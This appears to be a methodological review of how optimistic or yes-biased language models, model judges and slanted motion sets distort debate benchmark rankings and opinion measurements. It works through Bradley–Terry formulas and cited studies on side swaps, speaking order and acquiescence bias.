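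One sentence of background had a far larger effect than the warning. When Cho and Koshiyama added a favourable detail to a scenario, such as the student having already answered several practice questions correctly, the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet rose by 13 to 15 points, while an unfavourable detail lowered them by 7 to 10. The background notes for a motion could therefore influence a model judge more than its own tilt does, at least if that tilt is as small as the differences in the table.

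The benchmark's two side experiments, on seven models and ten scenarios, use the same formula and have the same problem. In one, models rated the significance of a scenario's opportunities and of its risks, and every Skew was positive, from +16 to +42. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models rate opportunities as more significant than risks, but the scores show only that the two ratings added up to between 116 and 142, which would happen if a model rated both as fairly significant. In the other experiment, models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Llama 3.3 70B had a Skew of −69.6, so its two ratings added up to about 30. This means it recommended neither option strongly, which doesn't necessarily make it cautious.

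### How models compare with people

Comparing models' answers with people's avoids the problem of unknown true chances. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 406 questions from existing surveys, mostly about social and political attitudes. The models answered in the role of people with the same backgrounds as the real respondents. A score of zero means the model's answers match people's on average, and a positive score means the model leans towards the kinder, safer or more socially approved options.

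Li and colleagues' category nearest to hope, fairness optimism, shifted only a little, by between −0.026 and +0.057 in individual models. Harm aversion shifted more, by 0.066 on average. On a question with two options, that would mean about 13 in every 100 answers moving from the riskier option to the safer one.

For motions, the aversion to harm might matter more than the optimism. A generator that prefers safe options could produce many proposals for rules and safeguards, like six of the eight motions that Mazur prints for the LLM Debate Benchmark, even if it didn't favor hopeful forecasts. The shift was largest when a model answered as itself, smaller when it played a particular person, and smallest when it predicted what that person would say. A generator given no persona writes as itself, so its motions might show the larger shift, but nobody has checked whether a shift in survey answers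 carries over to motions.

Psychologists have long reported that people overestimate their chances of good outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama took the idea for their benchmark from that research, but left a matched test on people to future work. *Human Language Reveals a Universal Positivity Bias*, a 2014 paper by Dodds and colleagues that Cho and Koshiyama cite, reports that human language as a whole also leans positive. A cheerful text is therefore evidence of something peculiar to models only if people writing on the same subject are less cheerful.

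Language models write more positively than people in some comparisons, though the gap varies widely. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored sentences with VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of text from −1 to +1. The human sentences averaged 0.135. Gemma's averaged 0.146 and Llama's 0.160, both close to the human average, but GPT-4o's averaged 0.260. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) used the same program on chat conversations and found the models' messages clearly more positive than people's. Two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the rest, and o3 came closest to the human conversations. Li and colleagues likewise found that the shift in survey answers shrank in all three models whose reasoning they switched on.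 Results from older chat models may therefore overstate how positive a newer generator's writing would be.

The cheerfulness seen in chat does not appear in English argumentative writing, which is closer to debate motions. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked six models to improve student essays and other short argumentative texts. They expected that a positivity bias might appear and even turn an argument against something into one in favour of it. They excluded two models whose output was barely legible. The other four made the English texts less positive on average, and only the short German texts became more positive.

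Huber and Niklaus looked most closely at a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It made 335 texts more than 20% more negative and 211 more than 20% more positive, and left 203 in between. Most of the originals had scores near zero, so small changes in tone produced large percentages. The average tone score fell from 0.132 to 0.114, which is still slightly positive. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the models tend to make arguments more neutral.

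This is the best available evidence on how models handle argumentative prose, and it counts against a general tendency towards cheerful wording. It is little help in predicting which claim a model would choose to argue for, because the claim in every text was fixed in advance. The tone of a text also doesn't always match its claim. *Banning phones will help children make friends and enjoy school* is full of pleasant words, but its underlying claim is that phones are bad for children.

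### Gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, come closer to measuring a preference for good outcomes over bad ones. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They do not take the answers as evidence that models feel anything. The gambles had stated odds of 50:50, so the ratings don't depend on how likely the model thinks a win is.

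Eight of the nine chat models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more near +50, the top of the scale, and losses of the same size at about −26. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally, and when people choose between gambles, they usually give losses more weight.

The gap depended on how Marks and Vollberg asked the question. When they put all the amounts in one prompt for two of the models, GPT-5 nano's gap vanished and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. When models had to choose between gambles, they gave little or no extra weight to either gains or losses. In a task about share prices, the same two models again showed a gap when asked single questions, but not when they could compare.

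If this carried over to motions, the way a developer requests them could affect the slant. A generator that writes fifty motions in one request can compare them and might detect that most are hopeful, while one that writes a single motion per request has no others to compare it with, much like a model that rates one amount at a time. Marks and Vollberg did not test writing, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

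### Training as a cause

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Raters may prefer pleasant answers, so post-training is an obvious possible cause of any lean towards the hopeful side.

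Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chat versions. Post-training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9. The largest change was in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which went from −17.5 to +36.0. Skew fell by 2.8 points in a Mistral model, but only about 11% of its base version's answers were in a usable format. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

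Because Skew measures the sum of two answers, these figures describe a change in yes-bias. The smallest Llama model's two answers added up to about 66 on average before post-training and about 107 afterwards. Qwen3-14B became more consistent, with its sum going from 116 to almost exactly 100. Two smaller Qwen models became less consistent, with the sum falling from about 100 to 84.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 87.6 to 78.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. The paper gives no separate averages for success and failure in these pairs, so it is unknown whether any of the eleven models became more hopeful.

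The comparison is still good evidence that post-training matters and that its effects differ between families of models. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Meta rewarded Llama mainly for being helpful, which may encourage overconfident answers, while Alibaba gave more weight to truthfulness in training Qwen. Models in a family share much of their training, so five Qwen results in the same direction are weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

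Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their survey questions. Post-training shifted the answers towards the benevolent options in four of five sizes of Qwen2.5, all but the 3-billion-parameter model. One model, Qwen2.5 7B, appears in both studies. Post-training made its survey answers more benevolent but lowered its Skew from +14.6 to +9.0. If both scores measured positivity, the same training would have made the model both more and less positive.

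Pre-training may also contribute to the gap. Marks and Vollberg gave their rating task to one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and it too rated gains more strongly than losses, at about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. They treat this result as preliminary. Base models learn mostly from human writing, which leans positive. The model can't have copied the gap directly from human ratings, however, because people in the same task rate gains and losses about equally.

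## What slanted motions do to win rates and rankings

A slanted set of motions doesn't necessarily distort a ranking. The effect depends on whether one side of each motion is easier to win and whether some debaters benefit more than others from getting that side. The Bradley–Terry formula has a term only for skill, but adding a term for the side is enough to calculate both effects.

### A side advantage in the formula

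Let d be the skill gap between models A and B, and let c be PRO's side advantage on a motion. A side advantage is the extra chance of winning that a debater gets from its side, whatever its skill, and here c is on the same scale as skill. A's chances of beating B are then:

P(A wins as PRO) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + c)))

P(A wins as CON) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − c)))

If CON has the easier job, c is negative. The table below shows A's results when A's skill exceeds B's by 1. The "apparent gap" is the skill gap you would get by putting A's average into the ordinary formula.

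| c | A wins as PRO | A wins as CON | A's average | Apparent gap | Motions where one model wins both debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 | 61% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 | 29% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.20 | 13% |

When c is 2, A wins 95% of its debates as PRO and only 27% as CON, although it is the better debater throughout. Its average is 61%, so its lead over B appears less than half as large as it really is. When c is 3, the average is 55% and four fifths of the lead has disappeared.

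Swapping sides still ranks the two models correctly, because the better debater's average win rate stays above 50% however much the motion favors one side. But the swap can't restore the size of the gap between them. On a very uneven motion, each model usually wins one of the two debates, which reveals little about either model.

Making c negative only swaps the PRO and CON columns in the table. So a set in which half the motions favour PRO by 2 and half favour CON by 2 hides as much of the skill gap as a set in which every motion favours PRO by 2. In the mixed set, PRO would win half of all debates between equal models, so a researcher who checked only PRO's overall win rate would find nothing wrong. A set of 100 hopeful motions has a strong slant, but it hides none of the gap if each motion is as easy to attack as to defend.

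Scoring only double wins, the motions on which one model wins both debates, avoids the problem. A takes 88% of them in every row of the table, because the odds of A winning both debates rather than losing both are exp(d + c) × exp(d − c) = exp(2d), which does not depend on c. Moniri and colleagues awarded topics this way. But when motions are uneven, most of the data goes unused. At c = 3, only 13 motions in 100 produce a double win, compared with 61 at c = 0, so a benchmark would need four to five times as many motions for the same precision.

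The guarantee about the order also applies only to two models that debate each other. Large benchmarks compare many models through shared opponents, so uneven motions can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A is ahead of model C by 1, but they debate motions with a side advantage of 3, so A wins 55%. Model B is ahead of C by only 0.5, but it debates C on even motions and wins 62%. The ordinary formula would rank B above A. If each pair debates randomly drawn motions, these differences in motions should average out over many debates, but in a benchmark with hundreds of topics, any two models may debate each other only a few times.

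### A preference that survives the side swap

Swapping sides gives each model a turn with any advantage that comes from the motion, but one model's own preference for a side may still affect the score. No one appears to have measured this effect for hopeful motions, so the following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose two models are equally skilled and the motions are even, but one model, H, gains 0.6 when it argues for a hopeful claim as PRO. It gains nothing when it defends the hopeful side as CON, perhaps because it is good at building an optimistic case but not especially good at rebutting a pessimistic one. If PRO is hopeful on every motion, H wins 65% of its debates as PRO and 50% as CON, or about 57% overall. If the researcher rewrites half the motions so that PRO is gloomy, H wins about 54%. If PRO is always gloomy, H wins 50%. All three sets cover the same issues, and the models swap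 sides on every motion in each set.

A win rate of 57% corresponds to a skill gap of 0.29, which could be enough to move a model up a place or two in a crowded ranking. But slant affects H's win rate in this example only because H must be PRO to get its bonus. If H gained 0.6 whenever it argued the hopeful side, including as CON, it would win 57% on all three sets, because a side swap gives it the hopeful side exactly once per motion, however the motion is worded. If H also lost 0.6 whenever it argued the gloomy side, the gain and the loss would cancel and it would win 50%.

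If both models gained 0.6 from arguing PRO on hopeful motions, the bonus would work like a side advantage of 0.6 and neither model would come out ahead. So in a tournament with a side swap, the direction of the motions favours one of two otherwise equal models only if that model gains more than its opponent from proposing hopeful claims in particular. This is a much narrower condition than a preference for hopeful claims among some models, and the evidence on beliefs and persuasion isn't a direct test of it.

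Swapping sides can't correct for a skewed choice of topics. Suppose A is ahead of B by 1 on motions about technology and behind by 1 on motions about farming. On a list with equal numbers of each, both models win half their debates. If a generator instead writes 80% of the motions about technology, A wins 64%. Exchanging PRO and CON doesn't reduce A's advantage, because A has it on both sides of every technology motion. The 64% would be a fair score if the benchmark were presented as a test of debating technology, but misleading if it were presented as a test of debating in general.

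### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, provide the closest evidence on how preferences affect debating. They collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go. They asked four models each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145.

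The four models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In the simultaneous version, both models wrote each round's argument without seeing the other's. Every pair debated every question twice, swapping stances, and Haiku judged each debate twice, reversing the order of the arguments the second time. OpenAI's o3 won 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet won 63% against Gemini and 56% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 56% against Gemini.

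The same win rate can come from different skill gaps, depending on how slanted the motions are. For example, o3's 61% against Sonnet could come from a skill gap of 0.45 on even motions, or from a gap of 1 on motions that give one side an advantage of 2.

To test the effect of belief, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two debaters, one arguing for its beliefs and one against them, and gave each debater its own Elo rating. Elo uses the same formula as Bradley–Terry on a different scale, where a Bradley–Terry skill gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed.

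The difference also seems to vary between models. When the debaters spoke in turn, Sonnet and o3 had nearly the same rating while arguing for their beliefs, but o3's overall rating was about 100 points higher. Sonnet apparently lost more than o3 when it argued against its beliefs. If this variation is real, it could affect a ranking, because the effect would mostly cancel out only if it were similar for every model.

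The main result could also have arisen because the side the models believed was easier to argue. All four models probably believed that the judge in the dilemma should refuse the bribe, and Haiku probably agreed. A model arguing for refusal could therefore win more often even if its belief had no effect on how well it argued. Swapping sides doesn't separate these explanations, because both models would do better when arguing for refusal. A cleaner test would use questions on which the two debaters disagree and have each debater argue both for and against its own answer.

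A second experiment gives this alternative some support. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare the arguments a debater wrote for its own belief on a question with those it wrote against that belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and can produce more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far the parallel extends to AI. If Haiku was voting partly for the conclusion it already preferred, better arguments for the other conclusion could easily lose.

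The study's questions also mostly differ from hopeful and gloomy motions. Only eight of the 145 seem to have been predictions or general opinions rather than moral dilemmas. On those eight, the researchers describe the models' answers as prioritizing science, innovation and technology. That sounds like the hopeful side, but if all four models lean the same way, the lean should mainly give that side an advantage and do little to change the models' ranking.

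### Speaking order

PRO often speaks first and CON last, so an apparent advantage for one side may come from speaking order. Carro and colleagues tested this by also running the debates with the debaters taking turns instead of speaking simultaneously. The second debater could read its opponent's argument before replying in every round, and its opponent could not answer its final speech. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more often than expected by chance. The exception was the pairing of o3 and Gemini, the strongest and weakest debaters in the simultaneous version.

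Changing the format also swapped the bottom two models. In simultaneous debates, GPT-4o had a rating of −35 and Gemini −88. When they took turns, Gemini had −54 and GPT-4o −60. That six-point gap is so small that the swap may be due to chance. The sequential ratings are also harder to interpret because the models didn't always switch sides between their two debates. Each model chose its stance in one of the debates, so if they chose opposite stances, each argued the same side twice.

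Having both sides write at the same time removes the second debater's extra information, but the judge still has to read one side last. That reading order might explain a puzzling result in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), in which ten models held 60 debates on six motions adapted from a world debating championship for schools. To make the debates fair, Prasad and Nguyen rewrote the motions so that both sides had something specific to defend. For example, one motion would require the G20 countries to join a single carbon market, and CON had to defend letting each country set its own carbon tax.

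A panel of six judges, two copies each of three models, gave CON 71.7% of the debates. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a thousand tries. Prasad and Nguyen found the pattern across different topics and pairings, called it unexplained, and left the verdicts out of their main findings. The judges' instructions list CON's speech after PRO's in every round, so the judges probably always read CON last, which may have favored CON. The motions could also have favored CON, since four of the six motions propose a detailed new requirement or limit, and a detailed proposal gives CON more to attack.

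If every motion were equally slanted, the 71.7% average would correspond to a side advantage of about 0.9 for CON. A skill gap of 1 would then produce a win rate of 70% instead of 73%, a small loss. But an average can hide much larger advantages on individual motions, especially if some favour PRO and others CON.

Earlier judges had a similar preference for the last speaker. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge debates between people on debate.org. Audiences had voted for CON in 63.1% of three-round debates, 55.1% of four-round debates and 62.1% of five-round debates. The researchers think this was because CON usually had the last word.

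They couldn't use those debates as they were to measure the models' own bias, because a judge that copied the audience would also favour CON. So they built a set in which each side spoke last half the time and won half the time, whether or not it spoke last. GPT-3.5 still chose the side that spoke last in about 64% of these debates. Both judges are several generations old, so the figure may not apply to newer models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, on claims about Covid and climate, speaking order affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than those of Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model. This suggests that order effects depend on the judge and don't necessarily shrink as models improve.

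If speaking order is tied to side, swapping sides balances it much like any other side advantage. If PRO always speaks first, each model speaks first once and last once. Speaking order then doesn't change which of the two models ranks higher, though it still shrinks the gap between them. If the same model speaks last in both debates, the swap doesn't remove the advantage of speaking last.

### The judge's own opinion

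A judge who already thinks delivery drones will improve city life may find the argument for them more convincing. In the formula, the judge's opinion adds to the side advantage, c. If a motion's wording is worth 0.5 to PRO and the judge's opinion is worth another 0.5, c is 1. An opinion that favors CON can cancel the effect of the wording.

Suppose a judge gives the hopeful side a bonus of 0.5 on motions that are otherwise even, and PRO is hopeful on 80% of them. PRO will win about 57% of debates between equal models. Reversing some of the motions until PRO is hopeful on half would bring PRO's win rate down to 50%. The hopeful side would still win 62% of the time, though, and the judge's opinion would still shrink the skill gap by the same amount. A judge's opinion therefore adds to a slanted set's effect on PRO's win rate, but the slant doesn't change how much of the skill gap that opinion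 hides.

The debates on moral dilemmas suggest that such effects can be large. In the simultaneous version, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favored the same stance, regardless of which models were arguing. If the verdicts had been random, the more common one on each question would have averaged about 58%. If the debaters were equally skilled and every question were equally uneven, 84.5% would correspond to a side advantage of about 1.7, in one direction or the other. A skill gap of 1 would then produce a win rate of only 63%.

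That conversion is rough, and it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from Haiku's opinions. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they didn't measure them. One side of a question such as "Do you accept the bribe?" may have better arguments. Dropping every question on which a debater wavered probably removed some of the most evenly balanced issues, so a typical set of debate motions might be less lopsided than this one.

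Sometimes a judge leans towards one side for reasons unrelated to the issue. When Liu and colleagues labelled PRO "A" and CON "B", GPT-3.5 gave CON 53% of the verdicts on their balanced set, and this rose to 76% when they changed the labels to "1" and "-1". GPT-3.5 also favoured whichever answer the prompt listed second. Even after the researchers shuffled the labels and their positions, it leaned towards PRO, and GPT-4 did so to a lesser extent. They compare this remaining lean to confirmation bias, in the sense of a tendency to agree with the debate topic.

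If PRO usually argues the hopeful side in a set of motions, a judge biased towards agreeing with the motion and a judge biased towards hopeful positions would produce much the same win rates for PRO. Reversing the motions would distinguish them, since the first judge would still favour PRO and the second would start to favour CON. Model judges also differ in which side they favour. GPT-3.5 favoured PRO after the other biases were controlled for, while the panel used by Prasad and Nguyen favoured CON.

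Using several judges helps only if their biases differ. Prasad and Nguyen's panel of three different models still strongly favoured one side, even though the six judges disagreed in 62% of the debates. Judges can disagree about many individual debates and still share a bias that shows in the overall results.

Asking judges for their opinions after a debate isn't a reliable way to find out what they believed beforehand. Raters in Belluzzo and colleagues' study tended to shift their views towards the side they had picked as the winner, so a rater who agrees with that side at the end might have started out undecided.

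Judges can also prefer some debaters over others, and swapping sides doesn't remove that preference. The strong model judges tested by Sternlicht and colleagues ranked the sources of speeches much as people did, but gave machine-written speeches lower scores than people did. Qwen 2.5 72B gave human speeches an average of about 4 out of 5, close to the human ratings. It gave speeches written with GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Every speech was scored as an opening in support of its topic, so the results don't show whether the judges favored PRO or CON. But a judge who dislikes one debater's style will dislike it on both sides of a motion, so swapping sides will repeat the penalty instead of cancelling it.

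### The Hugging Face championship

*Debate Championship for LLMs*, a December 2024 community article on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, describes a small tournament with no side swap. Each of the five models debated every other model once under each of two judges, for a total of 20 debates. In each debate, one model wrote a short essay in favour of a randomly chosen motion and the other wrote one against it. The motions came from an existing collection of more than 10,000.

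Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini won the tournament with five victories in eight debates, and three other models won four each. The article's ranking gives the last model, StarChat2, two victories, but its detailed breakdown lists three, two in favour and one against. Three must be the right count, because it brings the total to the correct 20 wins instead of 19.

With so few debates, luck could easily explain these results. If every debate were a coin toss, each of the five models would win four on average, and three or five wins would be common. A one-sided motion could also decide a debate, since the models never swapped sides and debated the same motion again.

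If the organisers had assigned sides at random, the missing swap would have added only noise. With the same skill gap of 1 and side advantage of 2, a model assigned a random side in each debate can expect to win 61%, the same average as with a swap. But its result will vary more, because it might get the easier side in 55 debates out of 100, or in only 45. Over 100 debates, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 4.9 percentage points with random sides and 3.5 with a swap. In this example, a researcher would need nearly twice as many debates to get the same precision without swapping.

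But the championship's code always gives the side in favour to the model listed earlier, rather than assigning sides at random. The first model therefore argued in favour in all eight of its debates, and the last argued against in all eight. StarChat2's record implies that it was seventh on the list, arguing in favour twice and against six times. All five of its losses came when it argued against the motion.

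This arrangement can produce bias as well as noise. The side in favour won 12 of the 20 debates, but that is too few debates to show that it had an advantage. Coin tosses would give it 12 or more wins about a quarter of the time. If its true win rate were 60%, five equally skilled models would average 4.8, 4.4, 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 wins, purely because of their places on the list. The difference of 1.6 wins between the highest and lowest averages is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst models in the actual results. Repeating the tournament 100 times with the same list would make the noise negligible but would not reduce the bias.

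A larger side advantage could even reverse the order of two models. If A is ahead by 1 but always argues the side with a disadvantage of 2, it wins only 27% of its debates with B. More debates would not correct this unless A sometimes argued the other side.

The article suggests that StarChat2 struggled because it had to argue against positions that liberals usually support, such as banning bullfighting, whereas Phi-3.5-mini got positions closer to its own views. That could be part of the reason, but the code also put StarChat2 on the opposing side in three quarters of its debates. Its record isn't enough to tell whether the problem was its politics, the side it argued, the particular motions or its skill.

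GPT-4o mini also checked the reasons the tournament's judges gave for their verdicts, and flagged personal opinion in three of ten verdicts by Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and five of ten by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the flagged passages appear to rest on the judge's values, such as one that appeals to a "moral and legal imperative" to protect refugees. Others mainly state that one side made the better case, which is what a judge is supposed to decide. The flags are therefore weak evidence about how often opinion changed a verdict. A stronger test would give a judge two equally well-supported essays, one for a conclusion it favors and one for a conclusion it opposes, but that is hard to arrange for a real political issue.

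Giving every model the same number of turns on each side is a compromise between fixed sides and a full swap. In the tournament run by Prasad and Nguyen, eight of the ten models argued PRO six times and CON six times, and the other two were off by one. CON's large overall advantage therefore did little to favour any particular model. But the models didn't switch sides and debate the same motions again. One model could have argued CON on the motions that were easiest to attack, and another on the hardest, and with only about twelve debates per model, these differences had little chance to even out.

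## What slanted motions do to measurements of a model's opinions

To test a model's opinions, a researcher asks it whether it agrees with each motion, or which side it would take, and adds up the answers. There is no opponent to swap sides with, so a side swap can't correct for slanted motions. If PRO has the hopeful side in most of the motions, a model could appear to have a hopeful outlook just by agreeing a lot.

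### The agreement formula

Let h be the share of motions in which PRO has the hopeful side, and assume that PRO has the gloomy side in the rest. Let y be the share of motions to which the model says yes, whatever they claim. The model gives a hopeful answer when it accepts a hopeful motion or rejects a gloomy one, so

measured hopefulness = hy + (1 − h)(1 − y)

Suppose 80% of the motions are hopeful and the rest are gloomy, and the model says yes to 60% of each kind. Out of every 100 motions, it accepts 48 hopeful ones and rejects 8 gloomy ones, so its measured hopefulness is 56%. With equal numbers of hopeful and gloomy motions, the figure would be 50%. The slanted set makes the model look mildly hopeful even though it has no view. A model that says yes to only 40% of each kind would score 44% on the slanted set and look mildly gloomy.

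The same formula can be written as 0.5 + 2(h − 0.5)(y − 0.5). The error is the product after the first 0.5, so it is zero if the set is balanced or the model has no habit of favoring yes or no.

If a model's opinions make it accept hopeful motions t percentage points more often than its habit of saying yes predicts, and gloomy ones t points less often, its measured hopefulness rises by exactly t points. On the slanted set, a model that leans hopeful by 3 points but habitually says yes only 40% of the time scores 50 + 3 − 6 = 47%. A model that leans gloomy by 3 points but habitually says yes 60% of the time scores 50 − 3 + 6 = 53%, so the test wrongly ranks it as the more hopeful of the two.

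Adding more motions makes a bias caused by their slant look more like a firm finding about the model. With 100 motions, the standard error is about 5 points, so a score of 56% could easily be chance. With 1,000 motions, it is about 1.5 points, so the same score is unlikely to be chance, even if the slant produced it.

### The Political Compass

The Political Compass, the best-known opinion test that researchers give to language models, has this problem. It asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements and converts the answers into an economic score and a social score. Its owners keep the scoring rule private, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 43 statements affect the social score. Agreement moves the score one way on 31 of them and the other way on 12.

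So h is 31/43, or 0.72, and a model that gives every statement the same answer can appear to favour one side on 72% of the social statements. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always chooses "Strongly Disagree" lands 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to +10. Its economic score is zero, because the 18 economic statements split evenly.

Their correction uses the existing statements. They calculate the share of answers favouring one side separately for the 31 statements and the 12, then average the two shares. In the invented example, the model gives hopeful answers to 60% of the hopeful motions and 40% of the gloomy ones, which averages to 50%. This works if the habit is equally strong in both groups and every motion is labelled correctly. It also gives the smaller group as much weight as the larger one, which makes the result noisier.

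Even after this correction, a score of 50% doesn't show that a model is moderate. Google's Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models tested, scored 50% on both scales whatever political role it was told to play. But when given no role, it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost four fifths of the statements, and these strong answers favored neither side overall.

### Asking the same question both ways

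The size of the error depends on y, which a researcher can estimate by asking about a claim and its opposite. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, did something close to this with five models. Acquiescence bias is people's tendency to agree with survey statements, which Braun puts at around 10%. He asked about each legal text in several ways. One version offered two options, such as whether a clause is valid or void. Others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

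In English, replacing two named options with a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. The number of noes also seemed high when the question asked about disagreement. Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no" whether or not it means disagreement.

Braun's counts support a different reading. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option, but Braun compares these noes with the number of times the model had chosen the second option. Llama 3.1 8B said no 1,390 times, far more than the 479 times it had chosen the second option. It had chosen the first option 2,915 times, so it would have said no about that often if it had been consistent. All five models said no to this question less often than their earlier choices implied.

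The next table combines Braun's English counts for the two questions. A consistent model would answer yes to exactly one question in each pair, for an average of 50%. The last column applies the agreement formula to the average for a set with 80% hopeful motions.

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Average | Measured hopefulness with no view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% | 58% |
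| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% | 49% |

Four of the five models have a yes-bias. The averages vary more in other languages, from 43% to 67% in German and from 53% to 81% in Polish. The questions were about documents, and most had correct answers. Braun tested only one wording of each type, and the models are several generations old. So the table shows that a yes rate of 60% is realistic, but we can't use it to estimate the rate for a current model answering questions about the future of technology.

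In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested newer models on questions closer to opinions. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 1.35 million prompts about 20 moral dilemmas. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed that action. Huang also varied which answer the prompt listed first and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

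The largest bias was towards "no". When "yes" came first in the list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a contrast of −0.91, on a scale where −1 means always saying no and +1 means always saying yes. That is a yes rate of about 4.5% across the two forms of the question, though Huang got fewer usable answers from this model than planned. A model with the same yes rate and no opinions would score 23% on a set with 80% hopeful motions, and would look very pessimistic. About a quarter of the effect came from the order of the answers and the rest from the words "yes" and "no". When the labels were neutral, Sonnet showed no clear preference for approving or opposing.

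GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, behaved almost the opposite way. Its contrast was only −0.08 with "yes" and "no", so a check that reversed the question would have passed it. With A and B as labels, it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42, equivalent to agreeing about 71% of the time. A bias against the word "yes" had probably hidden this preference. If the model had no opinions, it would score about 48% on the same slanted set with "yes" and "no", and about 63% with A and B.

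A model's yes rate varies, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral choices, and they concluded that earlier findings about those choices could not be upheld. Huang instead lets the model state its decision in its own words and has a second model, the judge, record which side it took. Two judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both recorded, and the results were close to those from separate numerical ratings.

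### Writing about an issue

People also encounter a model's opinions when they ask it to write something. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) contains 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", that come from real conversations with chatbots. It phrases each issue in three ways, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Eight models wrote texts for each version of each issue using 1,000 of the templates, and another model classified the stance of each text.

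With the neutral phrasing, GPT-4o mini wrote mostly positive texts on 67 issues and mostly negative ones on 44. When the prompt called the issue good, the counts were 167 positive and 1 negative. When it called the issue bad, they were 0 and 197. If someone treated these texts as the model's opinions and used the "good" phrasing for 80% of the issues and the "bad" phrasing for the rest, the model would appear positive on about 77% of the issues where it took a side. With half the issues phrased each way, this would drop to 46%.

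That change mostly reflects obedience, since a request to write about capitalism being good is an instruction, but the model's own leanings are still visible. The more one-sidedly positive GPT-4o mini was about an issue under the neutral phrasing, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text when asked for one (a correlation of −0.65). On 86 issues, it typically responded to the negative phrasing by criticising the issue while adding something in its favour.

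Neutral phrasing removes the instruction, but the choice of issues still affects the total. Röttger and colleagues count 25 issues that concern crime or hateful ideologies, such as murder and white supremacy, about which nearly everyone would write negatively. If all 25 are among GPT-4o mini's 44 negative issues, leaving them out would raise its positive share from 60% to 78%, even though its texts on the other issues would be the same. The name of an issue can also affect whether a text counts as positive or negative. "The reduction of carbon emissions" is one of the issues that GPT-4o mini wrote about most positively, but a text with the same opinions would probably count as negative if the issue were "carbon emissions".

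### Forcing a choice

A yes/no question about a motion also assumes that the model has a view. *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, by Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), tested models on questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. In an early trial, GPT-4o often picked one of the two answers when the prompt didn't mention a neutral one. It stayed neutral more often when the prompt explicitly offered that option, so the researchers included it in all their main tests. Even then, the five models took sides much more often when they judged or debated than when they simply answered.

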